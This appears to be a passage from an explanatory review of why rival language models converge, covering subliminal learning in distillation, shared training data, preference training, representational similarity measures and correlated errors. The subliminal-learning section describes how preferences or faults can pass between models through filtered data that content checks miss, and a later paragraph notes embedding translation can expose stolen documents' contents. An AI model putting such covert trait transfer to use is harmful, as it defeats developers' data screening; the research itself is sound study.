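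The explanation depends on the shared starting point. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and the teacher then takes a small training step *d* towards liking owls. On any set of inputs, including number sequences, its outputs change by approximately *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix recording how each output responds to each parameter. If the student now trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. To see whether the two steps point the same way, multiply them together:

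*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the product is exactly zero. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters, most of the difference between the two models' outputs has nothing to do with owls, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the student moves toward the teacher.

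Cloud and colleagues' results were mostly consistent with this. Among the OpenAI models they tested, traits passed between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share an initialisation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student either. The student chose dogs 10.1% of the time before training on numbers from a dog-loving teacher and 5.2% after.

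Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary for subliminal learning. They mainly used an open research model from the Pythia family, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3. The control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical size of the effect in those students. Chance alone would rarely produce a share above 5%.

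| Relation of teacher to student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

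Transfer between separately trained models occurred but was usually small. The strongest transfer often followed long training that also damaged the student model's general language ability.

In a second set of experiments, the student saw the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, and when Tang and colleagues removed the names from the training signal, transfer from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared. Little of the transfer between those two models therefore came from a hidden signal. Someone who collects answers through a rival's paid interface usually gets text rather than the full list of probabilities, so the number experiments are the closer comparison.

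*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained every parameter of the small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole cause.

For models adapted from the same base, these results mean that checking the content of training data isn't enough. If two companies adapt the same Qwen model and one trains on the other's outputs, its model may pick up preferences or faults that no filter would catch. The risk is lower between separately trained models. A model that Moonshot trained on Claude's text might well learn Claude's visible habits, such as how it plans a coding task, but I expect hidden traits to pass weakly if at all. Ordinary prose may be an exception, because it can carry more meaning than numbers.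 Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text.

### Model-written text on the web

A developer can also train on a rival's outputs unintentionally. In its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model's training data included web pages with a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

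Graphite, a search-marketing company, ran an AI-text detector over 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and concluded in 2025 that AI wrote about half of newly published articles by late 2024. Detectors make mistakes, and the AI-written share of a training corpus would be far lower, because the corpus also contains decades of older pages and quality filters may remove some of the AI text. But GPT-3's training data predates nearly all of this material, so this source of similarity has almost certainly grown since 2020.

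### Annotators, preference data and practice tasks

Rival developers also buy post-training data from the same suppliers. Scale AI sold annotation work to Google, OpenAI and Meta, but Google and OpenAI cut back their dealings with it after Meta bought nearly half of the company in June 2025. Mercor, which recruits experts for such work, relies on the biggest AI companies for its growth, according to The Information. Each developer commissions its own data, but the same people may well bring the same ideas of a good answer to each client.

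Public preference data gives clearer evidence because anyone can inspect it. UltraFeedback, a widely used open collection, contains answers from many models, scored by GPT-4. Training on it teaches a model GPT-4's preferences. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek did something similar privately by having Claude grade answers against written criteria, which would make Claude's judgment the target of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

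Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are practice tasks that a program can score. One example is a software project with a bug and tests that pass only when the model fixes the bug. Specialist companies sell environments to several laboratories, and developers who build their own coding tasks draw on many of the same public GitHub projects. This overlap probably makes models' coding skills more alike, but outsiders can't tell by how much because developers don't publish lists of the environments they use.

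### Does preference training narrow a model's answers?

Preference training could make models alike even without shared data, if it pushes them all towards the same kind of safe answer. Kim and colleagues summarise early evidence from Wu and colleagues (2024) that a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and that the effect was stronger in models with preference training. Adjusting the randomness of the model's output didn't fix this.

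Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, isolated the effect of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The researchers ran copies of one model on questions that invite common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong option. They measured how strongly the copies' errors correlated, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

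The correlation rose from 0.56 before DPO to 0.80 after it for Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the version with 70 billion. In a pair of models from Princeton that differed only in the DPO step, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the starting model was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to the smaller Tulu model changed little.

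Part of this can happen without any convergence on other models' answers. Suppose a model gets question *i* wrong with probability *pᵢ* each time someone asks it, and let *m* be the average of these probabilities. The errors of two independent runs then have a correlation of

Var(*p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

If the model is wrong 30% of the time on half the questions and 70% of the time on the others, the correlation between its errors on two runs is 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. If training makes it more decisive and these rates become 10% and 90%, the correlation rises to 0.64. The model is still wrong half the time on average, but it is now consistently right or consistently wrong on each question in about 90% of runs.

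Begin and colleagues showed that DPO makes a model more consistent with itself, which matters when someone asks several copies for independent opinions, as in a prediction market. They did not test whether DPO makes different companies' models more similar. Their comparison across companies covered four small models, all of which had been through post-training. Errors correlated at 0.40 between models from different developers and at 0.68 between copies of the same model. Measuring the same four models before post-training would help show whether the 0.40 correlation comes from preference training or existed before it. Models whose developers used the same preference data, such as UltraFeedback, seem most likely to converge.

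### Data that only one developer has

Other parts of a developer's data make its models differ from those of other developers. Google owns YouTube, Meta trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI can use posts from X. Licensing deals do less to make models different, because sellers often have several customers. Reddit, for example, licensed its content to both Google and OpenAI in 2024.

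Conversations with users may be a more important source of differences between models. OpenAI trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy for Claude in 2025. A product used mainly by programmers will collect different conversations from one used for homework or companionship. Each company also writes its own rules for how its models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and trains its models to follow them. These are good reasons to expect models to differ in tone and judgment. It is less clear that they also lead models to make different factual mistakes, which may come largely from pretraining.

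Outsiders cannot weigh these forces against the shared sources because developers keep their training data secret. OpenAI published GPT-3's training mix in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's training data in 2023, and no leading closed model has a public training corpus that researchers could check for duplicates. The European Commission's template for public summaries of training data, issued in July 2025, asks developers to list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. Those lists would let researchers compare which sites two companies used, but not which pages they kept after filtering.

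## Whether internal representations converge

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and record its internal representations, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. If two models have learned similar things, their representations should place the same sentences close together and the same sentences far apart. Measuring this requires a score, a choice of layer, a set of test inputs and a baseline. In 2026 several groups reached different conclusions about much the same models because they made different choices for one or more of these. Most used as their baseline either the agreement that remains after randomly shuffling the inputs or the agreement between untrained networks.

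### Two ways to score likeness

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models on all pairs of inputs at once. The researcher runs *n* inputs through model A, takes the list of numbers that one layer produces for each, and shifts every neuron's values so that they average zero. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the inner product of the lists for inputs *i* and *j*, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A large positive value means that the two inputs look similar to model A. Let *L*ᵢⱼ be the same quantity for model B. Then

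CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² · √Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all values of *i* and *j*. The score is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional to each other, and 0 if no pattern in one model's numbers lines up with any pattern in the other's.

For example, two models with a single neuron each might process three sentences, two about trains and one about chemistry. After centring, the values for the sentences are 1, 1 and −2 in model A, and 1, 0 and −1 in model B. The numerator is 9 and the denominator is 6 × 2 = 12, so CKA is 0.75. Both models set the chemistry sentence apart, but only model B distinguishes between the train sentences.

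Neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the set of the *k* other inputs closest to it in model A, and *B*ᵢ the corresponding set in model B. The score is the average over all inputs of

|*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*,

the share of neighbours that the models have in common. If an input has 4 of its 10 nearest neighbours in common between the two models, it contributes 4/10 = 0.4. Unrelated models would share *k*/(*n* − 1) of their neighbours on average. With 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10 that is about 0.01, so a score of 0.4 would be some forty times chance. With 51 inputs it is 0.2, and the same 0.4 would be only twice chance.

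The two scores can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models. If model B stretched long distances more than short ones, every input would keep the same nearest neighbours, but CKA could fall.

### Which layer and which sentences

A language model represents a sentence separately at each layer, so two 32-layer models offer 1,024 pairs of layers to compare. In 2025, Christopher Wolfram and Aaron Schein compared layers in 24 open-weight models by finding each sentence's nearest neighbours, the sentences with the most similar representations. These neighbours changed from layer to layer within a model but were approximately the same at corresponding depths in different models, so a layer halfway through one model resembled a layer halfway through another more than it resembled the other model's first or last layers. The models seem to go through a similar sequence of representations,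 which deeper models spread over more layers.

Models' internal representations are much less similar at some layers than at others. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 open-weight models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0 at the embedding layer, where a network looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, and 0.944 in the middle layers. They also split each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, from the activations alone, whether the model would answer correctly with better than chance accuracy. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

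Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, offer a reason why similarity should peak in the middle layers. They built pairs of artificial languages with the same rules for the overall plan of a sentence but different rules and symbols for the details. The best possible predictor of the next symbol works up from the symbols to the plan, then back down to the next symbol. A network that spreads these steps over its layers will hold the shared plan in its middle layers and language-specific details in its first and last layers. Small transformers roughly showed the predicted rise and fall in similarity, even when each was trained on only one of the two languages. The open model OLMo 3 showed a similar pattern on English sentences and their Polish translations. This is only an analogy for models from different companies, which are mostly trained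 on the same languages, but it suggests that they could represent content similarly while handling wording differently.

Measured similarity depends as much on the test sentences as on the layer. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured the distance between every pair of sentences in each model and computed the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means both models put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.48 across sets of varied sentences but fell to 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form and different content. Most collections of ordinary text mix many topics, and any competent model can easily tell chemistry from football, so a varied test set will tend to make models look more alike.

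Wu and Khosla also altered the sentences given to one of the two models. Paraphrasing them barely changed the correlation, from 0.47 to 0.44, but putting the words in random order cut it to 0.22, which suggests that the agreement depends on more than vocabulary. They then compared one model's distances between ordinary sentences with the other model's distances from those sentences to altered versions. Some changes of meaning had little effect on agreement, such as turning "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president". But when the alteration swapped "Nobody is riding the bicycle" for "A person is riding the bicycle", the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.18. Even lists of invented words, given to both models, produced a correlation of 0.31, so part of any such score reflects something other than meaning, perhaps the input's length or spelling.

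### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most of this work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different media, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of either would learn much the same model of the world behind them.

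Their evidence came from two comparisons. They first measured neighbour overlap among 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. Models that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models differed more from one another. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision model processed the images and the language model processed the captions, and the overlap score counted how often an image and its caption had the same neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. Language models that agreed more with a strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

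The trend was clear, but the scores were low. The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16, meaning that about five in six neighbours differed. With 1,024 image–caption pairs and ten neighbours each, chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of model clearly had something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflected strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

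Huh and colleagues proposed three causes:

- **More tasks.** Each task that a model must handle rules out some of the representations it could use, so a model that handles many has fewer options left.
- **Greater capacity.** If a best representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to express it and settle on different approximations, whereas two large ones are more likely to find it.
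- **Simplicity.** The preference for simple solutions that also featured in the argument from machine-learning theory may be stronger in larger networks.

All three proposed causes should apply to rival language models, which are large and have to handle nearly every task people do with text. The evidence that these models converge with each other is less direct, because the scores measured how well language models agreed with vision models. Two language models could each share 16% of their neighbours with a vision model without sharing the same 16%. A trend across models also does not show which cause produced it, since bigger models usually also train on more data and do more tasks.

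Some of the objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are aligning but argues that they can't converge to what Huh and colleagues describe as a statistical model of reality, because such a model isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that is easier to test, arguing that some of the reported alignment may reflect a growing number of possible accidental correlations.

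### Evidence from language models alone

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell University tested the idea of a shared arrangement by trying to translate between different models' text embeddings, each of which is a single list of numbers representing a whole passage. Their translator learned to turn one model's embeddings into another's without seeing the same passage embedded by both. They trained it to produce embeddings that a second network couldn't tell from real ones, and to recover the original embedding after translating it into the other model's form and back. The translations were close to the target model's real embeddings, even when the models had different architectures and training data.

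This is strong evidence of shared structure, because the translator had only the overall arrangement of each model's embeddings to work from. It could not have matched unrelated arrangements. But developers train embedding models for one job, placing related texts near each other, so these models are likely to be more alike than general chat models are. Translation also lets someone who steals a database of embeddings convert them into the embedding space of a model they control and recover sensitive information about the documents.

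*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Lee and colleagues, compared token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model starts from for each token. It reported that embeddings often had similar positions relative to one another in different models, and that the arrangement of embeddings close to a given token was often similar too. Lee and colleagues used this similarity to transfer steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more cheerful. A linear map carried these vectors from one model to another even when the models had different widths. Much of the evidence came from models of different sizes within one family, such as Llama 3 or Gemma 2, which have more in common than models from competing companies.

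Both results show that models share structure, but under the Platonic hypothesis, they also become more alike as they improve. To test that, researchers have to compare similarity scores from small models with those from large ones, and the level of chance agreement can differ between the two.

### Chance agreement grows with size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can score higher without being any more alike. One is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Even if two models have nothing in common, the products in the CKA formula don't cancel out exactly over a limited set of inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score for randomly paired inputs as

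√(*pq*) / (*n* − 1),

where *p* and *q* are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of independent directions in which their activations vary. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 50 in both layers, chance alone gives a CKA of about 0.05. With an effective dimension of 400 it gives 0.39. The chance level for neighbour overlap contains only *k* and *n*, so it stays the same however wide the models are.

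Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Huh and colleagues, like many others, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while a 32-layer and a 40-layer model have 1,280, and the best of many chance scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected inflation grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, which allows about a fifth more inflation for the larger models in this example. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar to each other.

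Their correction shuffles one model's inputs, so that the representation of one caption sits next to that of an unrelated image. They then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. The result shows what scores the procedure would produce if there were no relationship to find. With a threshold *c* that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, a raw score *s* becomes

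(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

or zero if *s* is below *c*. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.5 against a threshold of 0.3, and a larger one has 0.6 against 0.5. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so an apparent rise with size becomes a fall.

After calibration, CKA and other global measures largely stopped growing with model size, but neighbour overlap still grew. The distances between neighbours did not converge in the same way, so larger models seemed to become more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, after Aristotle's treatment of relations as a basic category, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

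### Whether the correction removed too much

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration could have removed the trend. A threshold for the best score across all pairs of layers in two networks tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance agreement, which may not be the layers that really match. Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.40 and would score 0.05 by chance, while another pair would score 0.35 by chance because its layers vary in more directions. The best pair's calibrated score is 0.37 against its own chance score, but only 0.08 against a threshold of 0.35. If the highest chance score grows faster than the real agreement as models get larger, the calibrated trend will shrink or reverse.

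They tested this on four older families of language models, pairing each model with 17 vision models on the same 1,024 image–caption pairs. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score. A value of 1 means the score always rose with size.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
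| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew much faster than the threshold. In the other three families, the highest chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues instead compared the two networks' middle layers, or their last layers, the CKA trend had the same direction after calibration in all four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question. Calibration barely changed neighbour overlap, as Gröger and colleagues had found.

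The reply has weaknesses too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, and three models fall into perfect size order by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it reversed again, to −0.88. Changing the order of calibration is therefore not enough to preserve the trend's direction. Avoiding the search over layers altogether mattered more.

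Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before scaling each activation vector to the same length. With capping, the middle layers of BLOOMZ gave trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without capping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. The growth of neighbour overlap had remained after calibration, but in these layers of BLOOMZ it depended on how the researchers treated a few extreme values.

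### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that uses only the identity of neighbours with global measures that use numerical distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues pointed out that this comparison changes two things at once. They asked whether the important difference was between local and global, or between structure (which inputs are connected) and geometry (the distances between them).

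To measure global structure, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. With 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, both this score and neighbour overlap generally grew with model size after calibration. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. The researchers concluded that structure converges globally as well as locally.

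Shi and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the near-identical rankings. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests these links made up about 88% of the links that two models had in common. The tree score was therefore mostly neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The remaining links, which carry the global information, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match grew with size in the BLOOMZ models, so the tree result offers little evidence that global similarity grows with model size.

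The other half of You and colleagues' experiment is more convincing. They kept the shared neighbours and shared links but weighted each one by how closely the two models agreed about its length. If the models' distances, after scaling, are *a* and *b*, the weight is

exp(−|log(*a*/*b*)| / *τ*),

where a smaller *τ* is stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at *τ* = 1, 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1 and almost nothing at *τ* = 0.01. Calibrated neighbour overlap kept 85.6% of its value at *τ* = 1, 39.2% at *τ* = 0.1 and 5.8% at *τ* = 0.01, and the tree score fell almost identically. Some fall is unavoidable, since stricter weights can only lower the score. But the growth with model size also flattened as the weights became stricter, so distances converge less than neighbours do at either scale.

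Wu and Khosla's October study found the strongest agreement globally, which seems at first to contradict this. On up to 10,000 sentences from two collections of web text, the rank correlation between two language models' distances averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. It fell to about 0.10 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the 50 nearest to the other in at least one model, and was 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 2,000 sentences.

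Some of this drop is probably statistical. Nearby pairs all have short distances, so a small disagreement can change their order, but it is unlikely to reverse the order of a near pair and a far one. Wu and Khosla show with an invented example that the score can also be higher in small neighbourhoods, so the drop is not automatic. Their average also covers a mixed group of 16 models. Eight are older encoders such as BERT, which read text in both directions at once and do not write it one token at a time, and two are versions of GPT-2. At most 15 of the 120 possible pairs consist of two recent Llama, Qwen or Mistral models.

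Wu and Khosla do not claim that their result refutes Gröger and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Models of every size can agree more about the broad arrangement than about fine detail, while only their agreement about neighbours grows as they improve. The low correlation among nearby sentences also fits You and colleagues' finding that models match better on which items are neighbours than on how far away those neighbours are.

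### Untrained networks and hard problems

Shuffling the inputs shows what score to expect when there is no relationship, but not how much of a relationship comes from learning. To test that, Usama and Chang gave the same problems to networks with random parameters. The untrained networks scored higher than trained ones on both CKA (an average of 0.864 against 0.612) and overlap among five nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435), which suggests that training made the models less alike.

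A random network still passes on much of the information in its input, and networks with similar architectures tend to do so in similar ways. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the raw similarity between language models comes from architecture. The chance level for the neighbour score, with five neighbours among 800 problems, is under 1% and does not depend on width, so it is hard to dismiss both scores as artefacts of size.

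This comparison is less secure than it looks, however. The 0.612 for trained models is far below the 0.83 to 0.90 that the same paper reports when it groups problems by difficulty, and the main text doesn't explain the gap. The lower figure could be an average over all layers, since trained models agreed much less in the layers after the decision point. But the paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point. Until someone repeats the test with matched layers, the safest reading is that untrained networks can look very similar, and that a high CKA alone is weak evidence about what two models have learned.

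Usama and Chang also grouped the problems by how many of the 14 models answered correctly. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, as did a comparison that included two models with about 70 billion parameters. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which suggests that models should agree most where they have understood something correctly.

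The pattern was clear in science and in questions about common misconceptions, negligible in common sense, and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics has fewer ways to reach a correct answer, so models that succeed must work alike, though they proposed this after seeing the result. For the other subjects, they suggest that attention plays a role. In the six models they examined, attention tended to spread more evenly over the input on harder problems, which could blur the differences between networks. The correlation was moderate, between 0.41 and 0.48 in size, and doesn't establish the cause.

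Internal similarity was a poor guide to whether two models would give the same answer. CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where a pair of models answered differently and 0.906 where they answered the same. Usama and Chang also trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be right, then applied it to other models. It was correct 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the classifier used from the activations, just 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. Such a weak classifier probably missed most of what determines an answer, so the small effect of removing its directions doesn't show that the models' shared representations have no effect on their answers.

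### Why the conclusions differ

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the score.

| Study | Models compared | Score | Layers | Test inputs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Vision with vision, language with vision | Neighbour overlap | Best match, for language with vision | Photographs, image–caption pairs | None subtracted |
| Gröger and colleagues | Language with vision | CKA, neighbour overlap, others | Best match | Image–caption pairs | Shuffled inputs |
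| Shi and colleagues | Mainly language with vision | CKA, neighbour overlap, tree links | Best match, middle, last | Image–caption pairs | Shuffled inputs |
| You and colleagues | Language with vision | Neighbour overlap, tree links, distances | Best match | Image–caption pairs | Shuffled inputs |
| Wu and Khosla | Language with language | Rank correlation of distances | Second to last | Web text, altered sentences | All pairs against nearby pairs |
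| Usama and Chang | Language with language | CKA, neighbour overlap | Varies by test | Exam problems | Untrained networks |

The largest apparent conflict is between Huh and colleagues, who found that more capable models are more alike, and Usama and Chang, who found that trained networks are less alike than untrained ones. Both could be right if training first makes networks less alike and further gains in ability then restore some of the similarity. Usama and Chang compared only finished models with untrained ones, so their data cannot show what happens in between.

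Test set size is another source of disagreement. In an earlier 2026 study that Shi and colleagues discuss, Koepke and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between vision and language models on up to a million image–caption pairs. With the number of neighbours fixed at ten, the overlap fell sharply as the test set grew, and they concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reproduced the fall on a smaller scale, with the median overlap dropping from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384.

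Chance agreement fell even faster, from 0.039 (10/255) for 256 images to 0.0006 for 16,384, so the measured overlap went from a little over twice chance to about fourteen times chance. In a larger collection, an image's ten nearest neighbours are also closer to it, so the test compares images at a finer scale. Shi and colleagues found that the score stayed nearly stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs. The fall in overlap therefore comes at least partly from the finer scale.

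Overlap also fell by different amounts for different pairs of models. Between copies of one 410-million-parameter Pythia model differing only in their random starting numbers, it hardly changed with the size of the test set. It fell moderately between different vision models and most between vision and language models. Very different models agree mostly on coarse distinctions, while models with the same recipe also agree on fine ones. Rival language models are presumably between these cases, but Shi and colleagues did not test them.

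The best-supported of the disputed claims is that independently trained models share more structure than chance would produce. It is less certain that this shared structure grows with model size. When measured by neighbour overlap, the growth has held up under calibration, but mostly in comparisons between language and vision models from 2023 or earlier, and one change in preprocessing reversed the trend in BLOOMZ. The evidence that distances between representations also become more similar as models grow is much weaker. Running the same tests on recent language models from competing developers, with layers fixed in advance and both shuffled and untrained baselines, would settle more of the dispute than another comparison with vision models.

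### The models nobody outside can test

Calculating any of these scores requires a model's activations, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give to customers of their leading closed models. OpenAI and Google sell access to embedding models, and customers could compare the embeddings using methods like that of Jha and colleagues, but the embedding models are separate products from the models that answer questions.

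The studies also test much smaller and older models than the leading open-weight ones. The largest language models they cover are Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters, while several of the leading open-weight models of 2026 have more than a trillion. Anyone could in principle run the same tests on these newer models, though the hardware would be expensive. Only the developers of closed models could run the tests on them, and everyone else has to work from the models' answers.

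## How often different models give the same wrong answer

Comparisons of wrong answers can include the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim and colleagues included several when they found that two models on the HELM leaderboard choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time when both are wrong. Other researchers report scores closer to 0.1 for similar behaviour. Much of the gap comes from how they count. They all use independent models as the baseline but make different assumptions about how those models would answer.

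### One pair of models, four scores

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 100 questions, each with four options, and that each model gets 80 right.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Only A right | 10 |
| Only B right | 10 |
| Both wrong, same option | 6 |
| Both wrong, different options | 4 |

The 60% figure is the rate at which the models agree when both are wrong, so it uses only the ten questions that both A and B missed. They chose the same option on six of them, which gives 6/10 = 0.60, compared with 0.33 if they had picked wrong options at random. Ten questions are too few to prove much, because random picks would match on six or more of them about 8% of the time. Large benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions that both models miss.

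This score leaves out how often the models fail together. If A and B erred independently, they would both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions, but they both missed 10%. Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, measures this excess. It equals (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *o* is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *e* is the share expected if their errors were independent. For A and B, *o* is 0.80 and *e* is 0.68, so error consistency is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

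Error consistency, though, counts the four questions with different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA, the score from Goel and colleagues, does not. Let *p*₁(*i*) and *p*₂(*i*) be the probabilities that the two models give to option *i* of a question. The observed agreement is

*o* = average over questions of Σᵢ *p*₁(*i*) · *p*₂(*i*),

which is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The agreement expected by chance is

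*e* = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) · *r*,

where *r* is the average over questions of 1/(number of options − 1). CAPA is again (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It lies between −1 and 1, and a negative score means that the models disagree more than independent ones would.

The factor *r* assumes that an independent model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Statisticians who compare two doctors' diagnoses don't need this assumption, because influenza is the same diagnosis for every patient and they can count how often each doctor makes it. But option B means something different in every question, so counting how often a model chooses B reveals little about its beliefs.

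For A and B, setting the probability of each chosen option to 1 and the others to 0 gives *o* = 0.76, since the models gave the same answer to 76 questions. With four options, *r* is 1/3, so *e* = 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. CAPA is then 0.107/0.347 = 0.31. This is lower than error consistency because CAPA doesn't count the four questions with different wrong answers as agreement. With two options per question, there is only one wrong answer, so the two measures are equal if the probabilities are all 0 or 1.

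Using models' actual probabilities instead of 0 and 1 can change CAPA a great deal. Suppose two models choose the same option on every question and are right on 80 of 100. With probabilities of 0 and 1, CAPA is 1. If both models give their chosen option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, CAPA is 0.84. If they give the chosen option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it falls to 0.21. CAPA can therefore rise just because models put more probability on their chosen options, even if those choices stay the same.

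*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) introduces correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA), which is the number of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer divided by the number on which at least one of them is wrong. For example, if at least one of models A and B is wrong on 30 questions and both give the same wrong answer on 6 of them, their CWA is 6/30 = 0.20.

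To correct CWA for chance, Tieman and Markou first calculate how often A and B would both be wrong if they erred independently, which is 0.04/0.36 = 11% of the questions that at least one of them missed. They multiply this by how often the wrong answers of all the other models in the study coincide. If those answers coincide 60% of the time, the chance level is 0.067 and the corrected score is (0.20 − 0.067) / (1 − 0.067) = 0.14. If they coincide only a third of the time, the corrected score is 0.17. Using the other models' answers raises the chance level on tests whose wrong options are especially tempting.

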